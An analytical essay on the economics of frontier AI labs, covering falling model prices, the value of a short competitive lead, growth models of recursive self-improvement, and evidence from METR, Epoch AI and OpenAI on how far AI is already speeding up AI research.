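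Few businesses have moved to the cheapest alternatives. These are mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of the best come from China. Businesses usually use them through platforms that host many models. Among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for such platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), and Ramp put it at 6.4% a month later. These figures overstate the use of open models, because the platforms also sell access to closed ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect on the number of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic.

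So something besides quality and price keeps customers where they are, perhaps trust, existing software or habit. This partly protects the leader from cheap imitators. It equally protects the lab in second place, which makes it harder for the leader to win customers with a small lead.

### How quickly the price falls

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $53 in three months, $28 in six and less than $8 in a year. In one of its examples, the cost fell faster. Scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science went from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than eighteen months.

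Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the cost of a given level of performance fell more slowly, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. They combined benchmark results with the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model they calculated the cost of completing a whole benchmark, because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more.

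Their results suggest that prices fall fastest for the newest capabilities. Among models with the highest scores on the science test, the price of a given level of performance fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. A lab would then lose the premium for being first soonest on the capabilities it had just paid the most to develop.

A lead can still be valuable when costs fall, since a lab without rivals could keep the savings as profit. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of its own GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Whether customers or shareholders gain from a saving like that depends on how close the competition is.

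Some evidence suggests that customers gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of closed models fell somewhat faster than the price of open ones. Anyone can sell access to an open model, so its price should already be close to the cost of running it. They attribute the extra fall for closed models to shrinking profit margins. They attribute about a threefold annual price reduction to better algorithms, more than to either cheaper hardware or competition.

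More recent prices support the same conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced cuts in the summer of 2026. The average price that businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by about September, according to Ramp, and Kharazian reported a further 21% fall in one month that autumn. Part of the decline comes from customers choosing cheaper models. Anthropic's own figures exclude that shift and show a smaller effect. Price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reported, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. Growing demand added many times that amount.

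### How far behind the followers are

A free model can usually pass a benchmark less than a year after the leader does. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. *The Price of Progress* cites a lag of a few months to a year for open models in general.

The gap may have narrowed since. In *Model release exhaustion* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz compared models' scores on a capability index. The best open model averaged 47.5% of the leading score in the first thirteen weeks and 70.9% in the last thirteen. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 80% in its best week, in May 2026. An index score doesn't show how much less useful that model was, but the price difference is easier to interpret. The popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models,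 cost about $0.50 per million tokens on average, and Fable 5 cost about $20. OpenRouter's data leave out customers who buy directly from the labs, so they probably understate demand for the best models.

By the time a fast follower catches up, the leader has usually released a better model. Epoch AI concluded that a company would struggle to keep an advantage with a fixed level of capability, and has to keep improving its models or offer better services around them. Staying ahead is also getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of any given score was falling, the cost of running the best available models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

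### The value of a few months in front

Suppose a lab gains a lead, earns extra profit from it for *m* months, and then loses the advantage when rivals match the model and the price falls to cost. Ignoring any later benefits:

value of the lead = (*m* / 12) × annual market × extra share won × profit margin − extra cost of getting the lead

Say that businesses and consumers spend $200 billion a year on models, the lead wins the lab an extra 10% of that, and 45 cents of each dollar of revenue remain after the cost of running the model. The margin is realistic, since the research firm PitchBook (2026) inferred a gross margin of about 44% for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. The other figures are invented. Each month in front is then worth $750 million. If the extra training and research cost $5 billion, the lab ends up with the following:

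| Length of the lead | Result in a $200 billion market | Result in a $1 trillion market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −$4.25 billion | −$1.25 billion |
| 3 months | −$2.75 billion | +$6.25 billion |
| 6 months | −$0.5 billion | +$17.5 billion |
| 12 months | +$4 billion | +$40 billion |

To recover its money, the lab needs a lead of almost seven months in the smaller market but only six weeks in the larger one. Both calculations assume that the $5 billion buys the lead. A lab with a one in three chance of getting it should count a third of the gain but all of the cost, because it pays whether or not it gets ahead.

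The price data give a rough idea of *m*. With a 45% margin, a job that sells for $100 costs $55 to run. If the price of equal work falls 13-fold a year, a competitor could sell the job for $55 after about 2.8 months. If it falls 5-fold, that takes about 4.5 months. Some profit would remain, because the leader's own costs fall too and customers don't all leave at once. But without further improvements, the advantage would mostly be gone within half a year.

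Labs also have an ordinary reason to pay more than the formula implies: they have bought computing power far in advance, while their customers have made no similar commitment. According to Franzen, usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of its revenue came without a long-term contract. Tully reported that Anthropic had signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which it cannot cancel.

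If a lab with a 45% margin loses $10 billion in sales and can cut its computing to match, it loses $4.5 billion in profit. If it must pay for the chips anyway and can't rent them out, it loses nearly the whole $10 billion. Falling slightly behind then costs about twice as much as in the example. Executives might therefore spend desperately to keep up even if they expect only a profitable software business.

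Even the labs' valuations can rest on that expectation. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50%. That revenue would be five to seven times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The valuation may prove too optimistic, but it doesn't depend on gains the size of the world economy.

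To reach sums of that order, the market, the extra share and the duration of the lead all have to grow. A three-month lead in the $200 billion market is worth $2.25 billion before the cost of getting it. If AI takes over so much paid work that the market reaches $10 trillion a year, and the lead wins an extra half of that market for ten years, the lead is worth $22.5 trillion. That is 10,000 times as much, because the market is 50 times as large, the extra share is 5 times as large and the lead lasts 40 times as long. Extending the lead to ten years without changing the market or the share would raise its value only to $90 billion.

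A larger market would attract more competitors, and current buyers show little sign of giving one lab half the market because its model is slightly better. To keep its lead, a lab would need an advantage that rivals can't copy, such as secret methods, scarce chips or a model that speeds up research on its successor. Anthropic appears to be counting on the last of these. According to Mowshowitz, the company makes recursive self-improvement central to the business plan in its prospectus and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

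## When AI research done by AI would widen a lead

Anthropic's plan depends on premise 3, that a lead lasts or grows. A standard economic model of research lets us check step by step whether AI researchers would make a lead last or grow. In that model, handing AI research over to AI can make a lead far larger without making it any longer in time.

### The growth model

Let A stand for the quality of a lab's software, meaning how much ability the lab gets out of each unit of computing power. If A doubles, the lab can train or run an equally capable model on half the chips. Let R stand for research effort. The model is:

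dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which A rises. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) captures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

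With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises, so a lab that relies on people has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

Now suppose that AI can do all of the research as well as people can. Research effort is then the number of AI researchers the lab can run, which depends on its chips, C, and on how efficiently its software uses them. So R = C·A, and:

growth rate of A = C^λ · A^(λ−β)

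Better software now gives the lab more researchers but leaves them with harder problems. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and progress keeps speeding up without any more chips or people. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

The table's assumptions are that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of A takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

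| r | Time for ten doublings | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 years 4 months | About a third |
| 1 | 5 years | The same |
| 1.2 | 3 years 9 months | Twice as fast |
| 2 | 2 years 4 months | Eight times as fast |

Software progress doesn't suddenly explode when r passes 1. After two years, software quality would have doubled about 3.5 times with r at 0.8 and 4.5 times with r at 1.2. In a race that might last only a couple of years, how quickly AI takes over the research could matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

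Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this model describes growth in the quantity of AI labour, not in its intelligence. A lab could also use its AI researchers to make its next AI system more intelligent, so the model may understate what would happen.

### Two labs six months apart

Suppose two labs have the same number of chips and follow the same path, but one is six months behind. The follower's research will get the same help from AI that the leader's got six months earlier, so the gap stays at six months even if r is far above 1.

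If the follower stays six months behind the leader, the difference in quality between their software depends on how fast both are improving. The leader's software is 1.4 times as good as the follower's if quality doubles every year (2^0.5), and 64 times as good if it doubles every month (2^6).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. A ratio of 1.4 would then be worth about two points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the follower would be roughly two minor releases behind. A ratio of 64 would be worth 27 points, and customers would regard the follower's model as long out of date. By comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

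This is the best argument that self-improvement makes a small lead valuable. Ord thinks a wider capability gap would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between labs could become large differences in power.

However, the gap in quality closes after the rapid growth ends. If software quality doubled every month for a year and then reached a limit, a leader with a six-month lead would be 64 times ahead at the end of that year and level with its rival six months later. To profit for longer, it would have to use those months to do something that the follower couldn't undo.

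The gap also cannot become infinite. In some versions of the growth model, A reaches infinity on a particular date, and Ord shows what this would require. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the AI researchers now run twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would have doubled infinitely many times.

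This works only because each cycle takes less time than the last, with no minimum. If designing, training and testing a new generation always takes at least three months, the doublings in Solomonoff's example settle at four a year, which is very fast but never becomes infinite. A rival six months behind would then be two generations behind, or a factor of four. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycle times can shrink towards zero, although growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last.

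### What changes the length of the lead

Real labs don't follow identical paths. If the follower covers *s* months of the leader's path in each calendar month, then after *t* months:

lead in months = 6 + (1 − *s*) × *t*

A follower that moves 10% faster than the leader did closes a six-month gap in five years, and one that moves 50% faster closes it in a year.

Followers have several ways to move faster. They can learn from the leader's engineers, who publish papers, change jobs and talk to their friends. They can train their own models on the answers the leader's model gives, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them, or they can steal the model. Even without any of these, knowing that an approach works saves followers from testing the ones that don't.

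The leader can also keep its methods secret. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence in METR's report on its research because the details might help competitors. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic calls the efficiency gains it is trying to protect "compute multipliers". A fourfold multiplier lets the company train a model with 25 units of computing instead of 100. Anthropic claims that these multipliers build on one another and are hard for rivals to replicate, and that Claude will eventually discover them by itself. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to describe its lead as durable. But if the claim is true, *s* is below 1 for Anthropic's rivals and the lead grows in months as well as in quality.

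A lab can also keep a model to itself for a time. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before its release. Until the release, rivals can't train on the model's answers or pay to use it in their own engineering work. However, the lab can't sell the new model during that time either.

Revenue gives the leader another advantage, because it can spend the money on chips. In the growth model with λ at 0.6, doubling a lab's chips makes it about 1.5 times as fast at every point on the path. But chips can help the follower just as much. If the lab six months behind has twice as many as the leader, it catches up in about a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs have paid for their computing largely with investors' money, not revenue, so a lab doesn't need to be in front to buy more chips. Alphabet, for example, can use its advertising profits.

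### Estimates of the loop's strength

Researchers can estimate r from the past. If software has improved at a steady rate, then by the equation above, the growth of research effort multiplied by λ must equal the growth of A multiplied by β. So:

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They collected estimates of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even without new chips.

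The answer depends heavily on what counts as effort. If efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. But labs have also been buying far more computing power for experiments. If effort including those experiments triples, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is about 0.8. An economist could therefore predict either an explosion or a slowdown from the same facts about AI progress.

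In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r. They also used wide ranges for the initial speed-up from automation and for how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated a chance of about 60% that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The ranges come largely from judgement, so these probabilities are better read as careful opinions than as measurements.

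Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do part of the work. They took r to be 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to Epoch's index. For progress to keep accelerating, that gain must raise research effort by another 1%, so a full point must raise it by about 15%.

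They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8 to estimate how much each point adds. When Anthropic released the older model, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude was making them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

Several of these inputs could change the conclusion. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. But the benefit from each point has been growing, which an average hides. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold is just as uncertain. They cite one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% with everything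 else unchanged. METR calls the calibration very loose and a first draft, and says that an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Naam's lower estimate, that the loop is five to ten times too weak, draws on the same economic model. Counting labour as only part of research can produce a shortfall of that size. If people's work makes up a third of the effort and experiments the rest, a fourfold gain in productivity raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point, which is a fifth of the threshold.

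According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data suggest AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He expects each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and says that maintaining the pace will take exponentially more computing and money. In September 2026 he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, though six weeks later METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

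A loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. If its strength is a fraction *f* of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, and staff and chips keep growing as before, the long-run pace is 1/(1 − *f*) times what it would be without the loop. The figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper put *f* at a little under 0.6, so progress would be more than twice as fast. On Naam's estimate, it would be only 11–25% faster. For a lab six months ahead in software that would otherwise double yearly, the ratio would rise from 1.4 to about 2.2 on the paper's more optimistic figures and to about 1.5 on Naam's, both far below 64.

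### Too few chips for the experiments

In the growth model above, more AI researchers always produce more research. But AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a lab suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers without more chips, most of them could be left waiting to run experiments.

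How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace computing, for instance by designing better experiments so that the lab needs fewer. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour, L, and experimental computing, E, start out equally important, then:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose AI multiplies L by 100 while E stays the same. If σ is 2, the lab can easily substitute L for E, and its research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, effort doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

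Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which describes how easily research labour and computing can substitute for each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the labs' mix of staff and computing changed as the relative price of the two changed. In their baseline version, labour and computing were good substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, so a shortage of one holds back the other. With only four labs and about ten years of data, there is no good way to choose between these results. Whitfill has also explained that the analysis assumes AI can already fully replace human researchers, so it doesn't describe the period before AI can do so.

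Eth and Davidson argued that labs might be able to work around both the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new model. Better algorithms, for example, let a lab run more small experiments on the same chips. But small experiments may not show what works in large models, because some ideas help only when a lab has the computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for pretraining had improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

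If chips limit research, a slightly better model is a poor way to get ahead. It gives the lab more labour when it already has too much, and a rival with more chips will overtake it. Whoever could buy the most computing would then lead, and the ability to buy it depends on investors, electricity and chip factories.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that an intelligence explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. If the explosion also required AI to improve chip design and chip production, it would spread power across many countries and industries, making it harder for one company to keep the gains.

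### Harder ideas and lossy self-improvement

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns to research is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that industries from farming to semiconductors needed increasing research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold.

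This isn't enough to rule out an intelligence explosion, though sceptics often cite it as evidence against one. It shows that β is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether β is larger than λ. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r was about 5. The chip industry had no such explosion because its chips couldn't do the research. Other industries had much lower values of r, and nobody knows which of them AI software will resemble.

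According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in a November 2026 analysis that AI progress had accelerated, but each unit of progress had cost more in research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but here too, how much less likely depends on the size of the effect.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a more practical argument in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), based on his experience of training language models. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects friction to absorb much of the benefit. He thinks people will look back on progress as closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

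Part of the friction is that AI can automate only a narrow range of research work. An AI system can experiment on its own until a model's loss falls, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers combine many ideas that have to work together, which is a different skill from optimising one number at a time. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, software meant to design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

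Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, takes the opposite view. AI has become very good at mathematics whose answers a computer can check, but has shown little ability to invent new fields of mathematics. Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, because labs care mostly about whether a method works, not why. An AI doing this research could make a lot of progress by trying huge numbers of ideas and connecting results from neighbouring fields. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already worked on its central mechanism, and one researcher Patel knows believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

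Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had made mistakes, and used Claude as the judge, the result is stronger evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it is better than the researchers'.

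Anthropic answers doubts about judgement by saying that large-scale research depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. That answer also makes the shortage of chips look more serious, and Anthropic accepts that chips or energy could be the limit.

Lambert's next friction is that adding more AI agents brings smaller and smaller benefits. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, and people have to direct them. One researcher can usefully manage three or four agents, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks every day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest can't, then:

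speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

With *p* at 90%, even an unlimited number of workers can't make the job more than ten times as fast.

The remaining friction Lambert describes is organisational. Computing for research costs billions of dollars, so people will argue about who gets it, and managers are unlikely to let AI systems use all of it unsupervised. He considers this a minor drag on progress. It could disappear at a lab desperate enough to win, although that lab would be taking a larger risk.

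None of these frictions prevents a few companies from staying in front. Lambert himself thinks that two or perhaps three labs are becoming an oligopoly, with the best models and the money to build the next ones. And Amdahl's law allows a very large speed-up if people's share of the work becomes small enough. Anthropic imagines researchers who spend most of their time choosing a direction, which is a few per cent of the work. If that share were 5% and AI did everything else almost instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast. Software that now doubles in quality every year would double about every two and a half weeks, and a lab six months behind would trail by a factor of about a thousand. At the threefold speed-up that Brown considers enormous, the factor would be 2.8.

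## How far AI has already sped up AI research

METR has made the most detailed outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a frontier lab. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half people full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

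In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for METR's choice of method. Other methods give estimates from 1.1, which would barely be an acceleration, to 2.9.

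When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the combined figure may understate Anthropic's progress.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old level. METR thinks other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent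 further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

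Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The difference between a speedup of 1.97 and one of 2 is far too small to measure. Cotra judges from the public version of the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

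### One doubling or continuing acceleration

A pace that doubles once is very different from a pace that doubles every year, but the two look the same at first. This table counts progress in years' worth at the old pace:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pace doubles once | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Pace doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

METR had about one year of data after the change. A single, lasting doubling is also roughly what the growth model predicts if the feedback loop is fairly strong but still too weak to sustain itself.

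The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that reasoning training could explain the faster progress without AI having done any research. In 2024 OpenAI began to release reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index then began to rise about twice as fast, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also doubled. Each lab seems to have doubled its pace only once. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, progress at the frontier should now be four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

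Epoch AI's analysis shows that a new training method can have an effect of this size. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve only to the earlier data, then checked how well the curve predicted the following six months. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past data well.

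A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted three of the measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This pattern is a one-time increase in pace, although several steadily accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where labs can train models easily because they can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

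Epoch AI published this in April 2026, so it can't settle what has happened at Anthropic since. Much of the argument about Anthropic concerns Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests the jump may have come from making a larger model than usual, in which case later models could fall back towards a slower trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. But METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and these kept rising too fast to fit that explanation.

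Progress could also have both jumped once and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. A one-off jump gives a lab a better model to sell, but only a steeper slope would keep widening its advantage over a rival that hadn't sped up.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry urgently needed shared measures for deciding when to slow down.

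GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as losses usually do, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and five and a half months at the new one.

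None of this shows that AI caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was making up for two years in which it had failed to scale up pretraining. In about March 2026, it released a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people made most of the discoveries at an ordinary pace, and the loss fell suddenly because OpenAI applied them all together and then trained larger models. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the rapid fall will end once OpenAI has used up its backlog of discoveries, so the next few models should be a good test.

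A sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't imply a sevenfold acceleration in capability, and neither Epoch's index nor MCI, an index that METR uses, shows a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026, in Swedish) reports that METR tentatively explains the gap by differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers, which loss doesn't measure. A lab that teaches a model to reason for longer can raise the model's scores without changing its loss, as probably happened in 2024 and 2025.

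Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record covers only pretraining, while METR's estimate for Anthropic covers finished models, so neither is a direct check on the other.

### Longer tasks

When Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizon measurements in November 2026, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The original measurements showed the horizon doubling every four months, and Anthropic gives the earlier figure as seven months.

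Part of that change may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anthropic's models passed through the easier range between March 2024, when Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of an hour and a half. The horizon would have risen sharply in that year even if the models were improving steadily.

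The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is otherwise fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human task times as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

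### From agents' hours to better models

The labs' most dramatic figures describe how much they use AI. Patel cites an OpenAI report that the top tenth of AI users among its researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds the same rate of growth. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

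These sums measure how much computing researchers think is worth using, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, but not what the computing achieved. OpenAI has also reported that its agents run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher works. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure counts running time, so an agent that spends all night on a useless experiment adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

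Coding speed is a more direct measure of research progress, but still an imperfect one. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Extra code is worth less if engineers have already written the most important parts, and somebody still has to decide what to build. If research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would only double the output. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, uses standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher at Anthropic can do.

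Research output is hard to count, so labs ask their staff to estimate the gain from AI. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in spring 2026 was the median answer from 130 people asked about Mythos Preview. METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its wording and small sample, and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

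"Four times as productive" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding definition, under which AI must help as much as if every employee, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Completing four times as many minor tasks would not meet this standard. The essay expresses doubt that Anthropic had reached that level.

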